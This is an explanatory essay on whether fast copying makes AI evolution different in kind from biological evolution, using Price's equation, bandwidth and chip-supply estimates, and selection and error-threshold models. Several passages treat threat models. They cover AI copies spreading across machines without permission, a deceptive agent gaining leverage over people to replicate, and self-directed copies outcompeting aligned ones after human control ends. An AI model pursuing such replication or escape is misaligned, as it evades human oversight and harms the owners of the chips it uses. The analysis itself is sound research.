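# Does fast copying make the evolution of AI systems different in kind from biological evolution?

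## What would it mean for AI systems to evolve?

Evolution by natural selection happens when some members of a population leave more copies of themselves than others because of traits that the copies inherit. Charles Darwin developed the idea for plants and animals, but it does not depend on DNA. For several decades, physicists, biologists and computer scientists have asked whether software could evolve in the same sense.

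An AI system consists largely of files. Training a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces a long list of numbers called weights, and copying the weights also copies what the model has learned. An agent is a model combined with instructions, a memory and tools that let it act over many steps, and it too consists mostly of files. Copying these files takes seconds to hours, while a human generation takes decades. Some biologists and AI researchers conclude that populations of AI systems could evolve far faster than living things and escape human control. Others reply that people still decide which systems to copy, and that speed alone changes little.

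### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: members of a population must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they descend from (heredity), and the differences must affect how many descendants each member leaves. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on how far the theory fits AI, calls natural selection "substrate-neutral" because it starts wherever these conditions hold, whether in cells or in anything else. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, applied the conditions to AI at length as part of an argument that competition will favour selfish systems.

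An equation that George Price published in the same year as Lewontin's conditions makes them exact. Let *z* stand for any trait one can put a number on, such as how often an agent finishes its task, and *w* for fitness, the number of copies that a member of the population leaves. A bar marks an average over the population. From one generation to the next, the average trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

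The covariance term measures selection. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies, and zero when all members are alike or when the trait makes no difference to copying. The other term measures transmission. Δz is the difference between a parent and its copies, and the average counts each parent once for every copy it leaves. Perfect copying makes this term zero. If copies bore no resemblance to their parents, transmission would cancel selection and the population's average trait would not change. Hendrycks points out that the equation requires only that successive versions be similar, not exact copying or anything like biological reproduction.

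Several parts of an AI system could meet these conditions, and it matters which one a writer has in mind.

The weights are the obvious candidate for what AI systems inherit. Developers vary them by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and anyone who copies the tuned file passes on what the tuning added. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, lists copying, modification and imitation as ways the traits of one system reach the next, so even a model that only learns from another's behaviour inherits something. A variant leaves more copies when more people download and run its weights. A stored file counts as a copy only once it starts running on a machine.

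An agent's code and instructions can change while its weights stay fixed. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system in which agents modify their own code, the system evaluates the modified versions, and successful changes carry over to later generations. This is why Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to examine the agentic system around a model as well as the model. However, not every change in an agent counts as evolution. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats a failure in one interaction as a local fault unless it affects later states of the system or how later updates happen.

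A prompt, the text instructions given to a model, is the smallest unit that can evolve. People copy prompts that work, change a line and pass them on. Researchers have also automated this process. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels count evolutionary search over prompts among the developments that push AI toward open-ended evolution. Their article, published in PNAS, set off much of the current debate.

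The product line is at the other end of the scale. A forum essay also titled *The Selfish Machine* restates Hendrycks's case at this level, treating GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as a line of descent and the market as what weeds out companies whose models fall behind. Heredity is loose here, because OpenAI made GPT-3 by reusing a design, a method and much of what its staff had learned, rather than by copying GPT-2's weights. Hendrycks accepts this as heredity, since developers who train a model from scratch still reuse successful architectures and datasets.

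A claim about the speed of AI evolution means little unless we know what is evolving. Someone can copy and alter a prompt in seconds, while the three GPT models appeared between 2019 and 2022. Lewontin's conditions for evolution are easy to meet, and Hendrycks's examples of evolution outside biology include web browsers and the ideas of the alchemists. AI systems also meet the conditions, but that doesn't determine how fast they will change or in what direction.

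### Growth, evolution and improvement

Growth means more copies, evolution means a changing mix of variants, and improvement means better performance at some task. People discussing AI often treat one of these as another, but simple arithmetic shows how much they can differ.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are running, 900 of variant A and 100 of variant B. If every copy leaves two copies in the next generation, the population doubles but does not evolve, because B's share stays at 10%. If each A leaves two copies and each B leaves three, the next generation has 1,800 of A and 300 of B, so the population grows and also evolves, with B's share rising to about 14%. If machines are scarce, so that A leaves 0.9 copies on average and B leaves 1.9, the population evolves without growing, because the total stays at 1,000 while B's share rises from 10% to 19% in one generation.

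Price's equation separates the two in the same way, because it divides by average fitness, which removes the growth of the whole population. If a company starts a million identical copies of one model, the covariance is zero, however quickly it starts them. Even *Darwin's LLMs*, an essay that argues for natural selection as a force in AI, says that not all replicators lead to natural selection. It counts digital files as replicators, Richard Dawkins's word for anything that is copied. The million copies may start to vary once each has its own memory and tasks, and whether evolution follows depends on whether anyone copies the memories.

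An AI system can improve without evolving. An agent that keeps notes and gets better at its job has improved, but if the notes vanish with it, nothing has evolved. Evolution without improvement is more troubling. Hendrycks points out that a system may spread by only appearing useful to its users, and a variant may also spread because it is cheap to run or hard to switch off. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), an article for TIME, gives the example of recommendation algorithms. Platforms keep and tune the versions that hold people's attention longest and discontinue the rest. The surviving algorithm may be an improvement for the platform but not for its users.

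One objection to the idea that AI systems could evolve rests on this gap between improvement and copying. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade the essay's author that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The author thought this impossible unless computers learned to replicate entirely without human help, and kept getting better at it. Recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses each improved version of itself to make further improvements, might cause problems, but it is not replication. That distinction is sound, but requiring replication without human help is too strict a condition for evolution, because Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the copying. Dogs and wheat changed a great deal under breeders and farmers who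 controlled their reproduction. Human control affects the direction of the change and the chance of stopping it.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues build their argument on the difference between two scenarios. In what they call a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment without anyone setting the criteria, and whatever persists and spreads becomes common.

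The Darwin Gödel Machine is a clear case of breeding. Its researchers chose the test and control the computers. Agents that score higher on the test are more likely to leave descendants, though low scorers can leave some too. The researchers can end every lineage by ending the experiment.

Computer viruses are the closest software example of selection in an ecosystem. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990) described how a virus copied itself from an infected floppy disk to a personal computer and from there to the next disk, often without the owner's knowledge. In the autumn of 1988, one spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, and brought computing to a standstill at many major American universities and national laboratories. No one decided which machines should receive a copy. Yet Farmer and Belin judged that these viruses did not evolve naturally, because random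 changes to their code almost always broke them and the working changes came from human programmers. The 1988 virus was therefore subject to selection like that in an ecosystem, but it did not generate its own supply of working variants. An AI system that could write working variants of itself and spread as freely would have both the selection and the variation.

Critics of Müller and colleagues accept the two scenarios. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry likens them to the contrast he and Simon Friederich drew between domestication and blind evolution. He argues that selection among AI systems does not by itself make them selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. A feral animal descends from animals that people bred but now reproduces without people, and Boudry thinks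 AI is not close to that state. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that one scenario can turn into the other. They argue that a deceptive agent able to act in the world gains leverage over people, which it could use to acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation. The two sides therefore disagree about how close AI is to reproducing without people, and speed matters because a fast process could bring AI to that state before anyone had measured how close it was.

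### Where the claim about speed comes from

Before today's AI existed, J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin expected a new class of artificial organisms within fifty to a hundred years and predicted that their evolution would be "extremely rapid". They based this prediction on the organisms' ability to pass on traits acquired during their lifetimes and on conscious design replacing random guessing, rather than on the speed of computers. Inheritance of acquired traits is called Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. In Farmer and Belin's version, the giraffe realises that a longer neck would help its young and genetically engineers them to have one.

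As evidence they pointed to human culture, which works by Lamarckian inheritance and took people from the emergence of language to the moon in perhaps fifty thousand years. They expected the Lamarckian evolution of hardware to bring an acceleration of similar size. The comparison is suggestive, but culture differs from genetic evolution both in how it passes on traits and in how often, since an idea can pass through several people in an afternoon. One can't tell from culture alone how much of the acceleration came from the kind of inheritance and how much from the shorter generation.

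In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks wrote that what matters is the number of generations, not absolute time. In a scenario he labels fictional and speculative, he suggested that several AI generations might fit into a matter of minutes, and that a human lifetime could hold millions or billions of them. Over eighty years, a million generations means one every 42 minutes, and a billion means one every two and a half seconds. The longer interval would leave time to copy an agent and try it on a short task, while the shorter would be enough to copy a prompt but hardly enough to find out whether the new version works. If a test decides which variants to copy, it is part of the generation time, and may well be the longest part.

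In TIME he argued that AI systems, free of biology, could "adapt—and therefore evolve" faster than even fast-breeding species such as fruit flies. He noted that humans need nine months to produce a child and about twenty years to raise it, while scientists have seen meaningful evolutionary change in fast-breeding species in fewer than ten generations. Ten generations take two centuries in people and a few months in flies, so his point about generation time holds. His step from adapting to evolving is weaker, because a single system can improve by adapting, but evolution begins only when the adapted version leaves more copies than its rivals.

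Another version of the speed claim rests on the medium that stores the information. Bacteria can acquire useful genes from unrelated bacteria, usually on small rings of DNA called plasmids, but only from those nearby, whereas a program can send a working component to the other side of the planet in seconds. Computers also correct nearly all accidental copying errors, so new code arises mainly through computation, including learning, and seldom through damage. If that is right, we can't infer the pace of AI evolution from the slowness of biological evolution, because the variants come from a different source.

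Müller and colleagues make a similar argument. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that evolvable AI could surpass biological evolution in speed and efficiency, because it could inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design without waiting for useful mutations. An article in Stuff adds the researchers' point that a language model might predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find the code and incorporate it. This would be horizontal transfer, in which one lineage takes a working part from an unrelated one. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". The announcement gives no figure for it, and in their reply to Boudry the three researchers ask for restraint in speculating about timescales. Farmer and Belin gave the same two reasons, inherited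 learning and conscious design, some thirty-five years earlier, and Lo and Zhao have since modelled that older argument mathematically.

### Three readings of "different in kind"

These writers agree that AI evolution would be fast. When they or their readers call it different in kind from biological evolution, they can mean at least three things.

(a) *The same process, but faster.* Natural selection works on AI systems as it does on flies, but with more generations per year. Each application of Price's equation gives the same kind of result as it would for an organism, and the applications follow one another more quickly. This is the natural reading of Hendrycks's remark about generations. The difference from biological evolution is one of degree, like that between elephants and bacteria, which can divide in well under an hour. Evidence for this reading would be that AI populations change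 about as much per generation as organisms do under similar selection.

(b) *AI evolution would be a different process because variation and inheritance work differently.* Farmer and Belin held this view, and Müller and colleagues give the same grounds for it. In organisms, mutations are no more likely to arise when they would be useful, so the transmission term in Price's equation contributes little to adaptation and often works against it. A developer who fine-tunes a model before copying it, or an agent that rewrites its own code to meet a goal, can make that term large and positive. A population could then adapt even if every variant left the same number of copies. It should also change more per generation than random variation and selection would allow, however long a generation takes. Culture and genetic engineering already work this way to some extent, so the process would not be entirely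 new.

(c) *The process is the same but crosses a threshold when it outpaces human response.* People need time to notice a problem, agree on what it is and act. They can correct a population that multiplies or adapts more slowly than that, but they may not be able to correct a faster one, even if it evolves in the same way. Müller and colleagues hint at such a threshold when they write of "criticality phenomena due to self-accelerating feedback". Reading (c) needs no new mechanism and could be true even if (a) fully described the process. The threshold also depends on people and institutions, such as who watches the machines and who can switch them off, so the same software might be past it in one setting and well short of it in another.

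The next sections test the three readings against the mathematics of copying and selection, experiments on evolving programs, and evidence of what today's AI systems can do without help.

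## How fast can software copy itself, and what stops the growth?

Software is easy to copy because it is stored as files. Hendrycks's idea that AI systems could go through millions of generations in a lifetime starts from this fact, as does the fear of an outbreak too fast to stop. The time it takes to make one copy determines how fast a population can grow, and the supply of machines that can run the software limits how large it can get.

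### Bacteria, viruses, flies and people

The usual example of fast reproduction is *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium. In ideal conditions, one cell can become two within 20 minutes, according to *How fast do bacteria multiply?* from VAAM, the German society for microbiology. *Clostridium perfringens*, which causes gangrene, can divide in nine minutes. Conditions are rarely ideal, though. BioNumbers' *"Rule of thumb" for the cell cycle (generation time)* gives *E. coli* a doubling time of 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes, and Omni Calculator gives several hours in the human intestine.

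*E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes even though copying its DNA takes 40 minutes, as Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* explains. The bacterium starts new rounds of copying before earlier ones have finished, so a newborn cell inherits a chromosome that is already partly copied for its own offspring.

Viruses can multiply even faster. T4, a virus that infects *E. coli*, bursts the cell about half an hour after entering it and releases a hundred or more new viruses. A population would have to double every four and a half minutes to grow a hundredfold in half an hour.

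Animals reproduce much more slowly. A fruit fly takes about ten days to grow from egg to adult in a warm laboratory, and human parents are usually 20 to 40 years older than their children. Doubling time can be much shorter than generation time. A female fly lays hundreds of eggs, so a well-fed population doubles several times in each generation.

### How long it takes to send a model

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), stored at one byte (eight bits) each, occupies one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a speed found in data centres, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, a reasonable speed for a home connection. A small model with seven billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, occupies 3.5 gigabytes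 and takes under five minutes to send over the same home connection.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current model to compare with these round numbers. Moonshot released the model's weights in July 2026, so anyone can download them. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at any one time. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, downloaded the files and counted about 1.56 trillion bytes, a little over half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format. The table compares K3 with the round-number examples and two models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The DeepSeek sizes come from *Massive Scale and Efficiency Architecture*.

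| What is copied | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small program | 1 megabyte | 0.08 seconds | under 1 millisecond |
| 7 billion parameters, half a byte each | 3.5 gigabytes | 4 min 40 s | 3 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 160 gigabytes | 3.6 hours | 2 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 865 gigabytes | 19 hours | 12 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
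| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 35 hours | 21 minutes |

A fast connection transfers one of the largest public models in about the time that *E. coli* takes to divide, so fast replication alone is not new to life. A home connection takes more than a day.

The times are similar, but the amounts of information are very different. The genome of *E. coli* has roughly five million base pairs, which at two bits each come to a little over a megabyte. Kimi K3 is more than a million times larger. The network moves bits over two million times as fast as the bacterium's enzymes copy them, but a large model's size cancels nearly all of that advantage. Computer worms can spread much faster than any large model could because they are small.

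### From a stored file to a running copy

Few machines can run Kimi K3 once its files have arrived. Yotta Labs (2026), which also rents out chips, points out that even eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each barely hold the weights, leaving almost no room for the text the model is working on. Spheron, a competitor, describes two arrangements that work: eight of Nvidia's recent B300 chips, or 32 of its older H100s spread over four machines. In mid-November 2026 it charged $53.92 an hour for the first and $70.40 for the second, at "spot" rates, which are cheaper because the provider can take the machines back at short notice. At the lower price, one running copy costs about $1,300 a day.

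The chips also have to be close together. Splitting the model over several machines in this way requires InfiniBand, a very fast connection used inside data centres, according to *Kimi K3*, a setup page for the widely used model-running program vLLM. Thirty-two H100s scattered around the internet would not work for this setup. Each machine may also need its own set of files, since Hyperstack checked a complete download on each of its four machines. If four machines share one 10-gigabit connection and each downloads everything, the transfer takes 83 minutes instead of 21.

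Before any of this, someone or something has to find free machines and pay for them, and afterwards the machines have to start and load the weights. If a drive reads five gigabytes a second, loading 1.56 terabytes from it adds about five minutes. Finding and paying could take seconds for a customer with an account and spare quota, or days for someone without either. If each copy makes one further copy at a time, the doubling time is the sum of these steps:

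Td = time to find and pay for a machine + time to transfer + time to start

If finding and starting a new machine takes an hour, Kimi K3's doubling time rises from 21 minutes to 81. The small model's rises from under five minutes to about 65, a much larger proportional increase. A faster network then hardly helps. For a system copying itself without human help, finding and paying for a machine may be the hardest steps, and tests of self-replication examine whether today's systems can do them.

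Copying an agent can skip most of this work when its model is already running. One loaded set of weights can serve many agents at once, and each agent's own instructions and memory may take up a few megabytes or less. An operator can therefore start another agent in seconds, until the chips have no room for more. The speed of copying agents doesn't show that the model itself can be copied as quickly.

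### Doubling and the ceiling

If every copy makes another in each doubling time, the population after time *t* is

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/Td)

where N₀ is the number of copies at the start and Td is the doubling time. This is exponential growth, and it soon gives absurd results. One *E. coli* cell dividing every 20 minutes would go through 72 doublings in a day and leave about 4.7 × 10²¹ cells. At a trillionth of a gram each, they would weigh some 4,700 tonnes. By the end of the second day they would outweigh the Earth. VAAM's own figure for a well-fed cell is 280 billion offspring in a day, which corresponds to 38 doublings, or one every 38 minutes.

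Real populations slow down as they run short of food, space or hosts. The simplest description of this is the logistic law, which adds a carrying capacity K, the largest population that the resources can support:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where r = ln 2 / Td

The bracket is the fraction of the capacity that is still free. While N is small, the bracket is close to one and the population grows exponentially. When N reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. Solving the equation gives the population at any time:

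N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/Td))

Suppose that a million suitable machines are available and the one-terabyte model doubles every 13 minutes, with no time lost in finding or starting machines. Twenty doublings turn one copy into 1,048,576, so under the exponential law the model fills every machine in a little over four hours and then stops spreading. Under the logistic law, the population is at about half the ceiling by then and reaches 99% after just under six hours. The exponential law fits a population with a perfect list of free machines. The logistic law is closer to a population that tries machines at random, because more and more attempts land on machines that already have a copy.

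In both versions the time to approach the ceiling is roughly Td · log₂(K/N₀), so it is proportional to the doubling time but grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. Halving the doubling time halves the wait but leaves the final population at a million. Dividing the number of machines by 100 cuts the final population to 10,000 but shortens the wait by fewer than seven doublings, or about an hour and a half.

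The copying could take much less than four hours. File-sharing networks cut a file into pieces, and each machine passes on the pieces it has while the rest are still arriving, much as *E. coli* starts a new round of copying its DNA before the last has finished. With enough pieces, and every machine sending and receiving at full speed, a terabyte could reach a million machines in little more than the 13 minutes that one transfer takes. A real network would be slower than this, and the population would still stop at a million however fast the copying was.

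### How many copies could the world's chips hold?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, weighting each chip by how much arithmetic it can do compared with one H100. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so between 12 and 16 million were probably running.

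At 32 H100s per copy, that stock could hold 375,000 to 500,000 copies of Kimi K3 if every AI chip in the world ran nothing else. This estimate is rough because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, while memory determines whether a large model fits, and because most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Still, the million suitable machines in the worked example probably did not exist for a model of this size at the end of 2025. Starting from one copy and doubling every 21 minutes, Kimi K3 would have filled all existing AI chips in under seven hours.

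Most of those chips have owners who guard them and customers who want them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so few chips were standing idle. A new copy would have to outbid existing customers or take over a machine without permission. A copy spreading at full speed would need a little over four hours to reach 5,000 copies, or 1% of the larger estimate. Renting the machines to run them would cost about $270,000 an hour at Spheron's lower price. If the software stole the computing time instead, the owner of the chips would lose income on a similar scale and have good reason to look for the cause.

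The ceiling rises because people keep buying chips. In its October 2026 figures, Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At the newer rate, it doubles every nine months. The total stock tripled during 2025. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues projected in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that about 20 million AI chips would become 200 million by the end of 2028. They seem to have applied the nine-month doubling to the number of chips. Epoch measures computing power, which grows partly because each new chip is more powerful, so the number of chips should rise more slowly than the article suggests.

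Even the fast version, nine months, is about 19,000 times as long as the 21 minutes that Kimi K3 takes to cross a fast connection. A population that filled the available chips in an afternoon would then grow only as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains why that supply cannot be sped up at will. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the special memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Each chip also draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so new chips cannot run until someone supplies the power.

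#### Can copies raise their own ceiling?

AI copies can increase the supply of chips indirectly, because customers pay for their services and the income buys more chips. In the first quarter of 2026 the annualised revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and Epoch expected the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year. But the same few factories still have to make the chips, and Epoch doubts that spending on this scale can keep accelerating unless AI first transforms the economy.

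Capacity can also grow by getting more out of each chip. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, explains the index behind this finding. Epoch estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has about 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of earlier context in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. This work depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, so a recent Nvidia GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, one of its predecessors. The index measures potential throughput, and when Epoch checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the estimate. Epoch expects Nvidia's next chips, Vera Rubin, to bring a gain of about 2.2-fold.

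For a population of agents sharing loaded weights, then, the ceiling has risen faster than the number of chips, but the gain came from new hardware and not from anything the agents did. A model could in principle make a similar gain in software by rewriting itself to do the same work in less memory. Halving the memory per copy would double the ceiling without new chips. Developers have already made much of the easiest saving by cutting the storage of each number from 32 bits to eight or four, and Epoch sees little or no room to go further. Better designs could still do the same work with fewer parameters. A system able to find them would weaken the claim that copying speed doesn't affect the ceiling, though it would do so by improving the model rather than by copying it faster.

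#### Small models have more room

The limit on the number of copies looks quite different for models that run on ordinary devices. DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 160 gigabytes, might run in compressed form on an expensive desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory by loading only the parts in use. The seven-billion-parameter model needs only 3.5 gigabytes for its weights and fits on many laptops. People use more than a billion personal computers. Many are too old or too slow, but the number that could run a small model is probably hundreds of times the number of Kimi K3 copies that all the world's AI chips could hold.

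Filling a billion machines takes 30 doublings, only ten more than filling a million. At under five minutes per doubling, that would take about two hours and twenty minutes. But home connections usually upload more slowly than they download, and the sender's upload speed limits how fast a copy can travel. At 20 megabits a second, the small model needs 23 minutes per copy, about as long as *E. coli* takes to divide, and the 30 doublings take nearly twelve hours. Many home computers are also switched off at any given moment, and most block incoming connections from unknown machines.

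The models most able to find and pay for machines on their own tend to be large, so few machines can run them. Smaller models can run in more places but tend to be less capable. This limit on copying will weaken if small models keep improving, because a laptop that can't run today's best model may be able to run an equally capable one in a few years.

### Hardware has to come ready-made

A bacterium needs little more than sugar, water and some salts to make another bacterium. It builds a whole new cell, including the machinery that will copy the DNA next time, so each offspring has its own hardware. Copying a model's weights produces no new hardware, and the weights contain no instructions for making a chip, so the copy can run only where there are suitable machines.

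Software resembles a virus more than a bacterium, because it carries instructions but depends on machinery it did not build to copy them. The virus T4 can multiply a hundredfold in half an hour only because the bacteria it infects are already there. When they run out, its growth stops, however short its cycle. Viruses have been subject to this limit for billions of years, and copying quickly has never removed it.

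Bacteria gain nothing by feeding T4 and have evolved defences against it. Software has an advantage over T4 because people build AI chips on purpose and will build more for as long as the copies running on them seem worth the cost. For now, an AI population's carrying capacity depends on how much hardware people decide to build, power and leave switched on.

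## Do faster generations mean faster evolution?

Once copies have filled the machines available to them, their number stops growing, but better variants can still replace worse ones. How fast this happens depends on the number of generations per year and how much each generation changes the population. The change per generation depends on how often useful variants arise, how large their advantage is and how closely copies resemble their parents.

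### What one generation can change

Plant and animal breeders predict the result of selection with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential S is the difference between the average of the parents the breeder picks and the average of the whole population. The response R is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The heritability h² is the fraction of S that the offspring inherit, between 0 and 1.

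Suppose the agents in a population complete 50% of their tasks on average, and a developer copies only a group that completed 60%. S, the group's lead over the population average, is ten percentage points. If the lead comes entirely from the group's code, h² is 1 and the copies will also average 60%. If most of the lead comes from luck, because some agents drew easier tasks, h² might be 0.4 and the copies will average 54%.

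The breeder's equation, R = h²S, is a special case of Price's equation. S equals Price's selection term, and h² is the share of it that the next generation inherits. Both equations give change per generation, so the change per year is R divided by the generation time in years. Making generations a tenth as long makes adaptation ten times as fast if h² and S stay the same, but shortening generations can change both values.

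Strong selection can make up for long generations. Since 1896, researchers in Illinois have selected maize for the oil and protein in its kernels, with at most one generation a year. Over more than a century, the plants changed much more than anyone could have predicted, and selection for high oil and protein had still not reached a limit. If selection is weak, bacteria can go through as many generations in a few weeks and change much less.

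### How long a better variant takes to spread

The breeder's equation suits traits that vary by degrees. For a variant that a copy either has or lacks, the useful quantity is the selection coefficient s, the variant's relative advantage in copies left per generation. If rivals leave one copy each, the variant leaves 1 + s.

Let p be the variant's share of the population. Its odds, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of 1 + s in every generation, and by (1 + s)^t in t generations, which is close to e^(st) when s is small. Solving for t gives the number of generations the variant needs to get from a starting share p₀ to a share p:

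t = (1/s) ln[p(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p))]

A variant with a 5% advantage that starts as one copy in a million needs about 370 generations to make up 99% of the population. Its odds have to grow from about one in a million to 99 to one, a factor of 99 million. The natural logarithm of 99 million is 18.4, and dividing that by 0.05 gives about 370.

*E. coli* dividing every 20 minutes go through 370 generations in about five days. People, at 25 years a generation, take 9,200 years. AI agents with a generation of four hours, roughly the pace of the Darwin Gödel Machine, take two months. The three cases differ only in how long the generations take, and on reading (a), AI evolution in general differs from biological evolution only in this way.

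Biologists also use the formula in reverse, to measure s. *FREQ-Seq2* describes a method for counting gene variants in mixed populations. It calculates the advantage of evolved bacteria over their ancestors from the change in the evolved bacteria's odds during a competition.

The size of the advantage matters far more than how rare the variant is at first. Starting from one copy in a billion instead of one in a million adds only about 140 generations. Cutting the advantage from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the time by ten, to about 3,700 generations. AI agents with four-hour generations would then need 20 months, while bacteria with the original 5% advantage would need five days. A population with short generations can therefore adapt more slowly than one with longer generations if its variants differ less in how many copies they leave.

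In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) derive a similar relation for AI lineages in a changing environment. The average number of generations a rare type needs to overtake a common one is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage divided by its growth advantage. They apply this to a population in which "aligned" copies use some of their resources to help people and "self-directed" copies use everything for their own replication. If helping reduces a copy's offspring by 5% and brings nothing in return, the ratio of aligned to self-directed copies falls to about 8% of its initial value after 50 generations.

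The change takes longer where people still reward helpful systems to some extent. Lo and Zhao simulated three populations after human control over copying had ended. The median time to get close to the new long-run mix ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations at their assumed rate of 50 AI generations per human one. Aligned behaviour still averaged at least 87% in the first human generation, although in one case it would eventually fall to 20%.

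These are illustrations, because nobody has measured the quantities in the model. Fifty AI generations per human generation means one every six months, which is closer to how often companies release new models than to how fast agents can copy themselves. If a generation lasted four hours, the same changes would take between 100 days and a year. The process would be the same, but people would have far less time to notice that the helpful majority was disappearing, which is the concern behind reading (c).

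### Waiting for a variant worth copying

The 370 generations are counted from a point when the better variant already exists, and selection can't create that variant. Lo and Zhao compare Darwinian with other kinds of evolution and show that adaptation by natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare enough at the start.

A useful new variant can also disappear by bad luck before it has spread. In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that a single copy with a small advantage s survives this early period with a probability of only about 2s, or one in ten if s is 0.05. If a population has N members and each new copy has a probability u of carrying a useful change, the average wait for one that survives is about

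1/(2Nus) generations

If a population has 1,000 agents, one copy in 100,000 has a useful change, and that change gives a 5% advantage, the wait for a useful variant that will go on to spread is 1,000 generations. Spreading then takes about 230 more. With a million agents, the wait falls to one generation.

One way fast copying speeds up adaptation is by producing a large population sooner, since a large population tries more variants. The effect stops at the carrying capacity, and it weakens before then. When useful variants are common, several spread at once and compete, which biologists call clonal interference. Unless lineages can exchange parts, two improvements that arose in different lineages can't end up in the same descendant, so one of them is lost. Software can avoid some of this interference through horizontal transfer, which moves parts between lineages.

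### Perfect copies and bad copies

However short its generations are, evolution eventually stops if every copy is perfect. Price's equation shows why when the trait is fitness itself. The selection term is then the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, so a population improves only while its members differ in fitness. This is a simple version of a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) states the consequence that, without mutation, average fitness can only rise. But the rise ends once the best variant has taken over, because no differences remain.

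Too many errors are also fatal. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much information a population can maintain when copying is unreliable. Suppose a genome has L letters and each has a probability u of changing in a copy. The whole genome then comes through intact with probability (1 − u)^L. Let σ be the number of copies that the best sequence leaves for each copy that a mutant leaves. The best sequence survives only if its advantage makes up for its failed copies:

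σ(1 − u)^L > 1, or approximately L < ln σ / u

This limit is the error threshold. With an error rate of 1%, a population can maintain a genome of about 100 letters when ln σ is close to one. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, a paper on the origin of life, points out that 100 letters encode a chain of only 33 amino acids, which is too short to be a promising enzyme. It is therefore a puzzle how the first genomes grew longer.

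Beyond the threshold, the population loses its best sequence. It then drifts among inferior ones, according to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*. Copying faster doesn't help, because σ and u are both measured per copy. A larger population doesn't help much either. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* explains that the threshold depends only weakly on population size and exists even in an infinite population. It also explains that Eigen's formula isn't universal. The usual derivation assumes one best sequence, with every mutant equally inferior but still able to reproduce. Real mutations can be harmless or lethal, in which case the threshold moves or may not exist.

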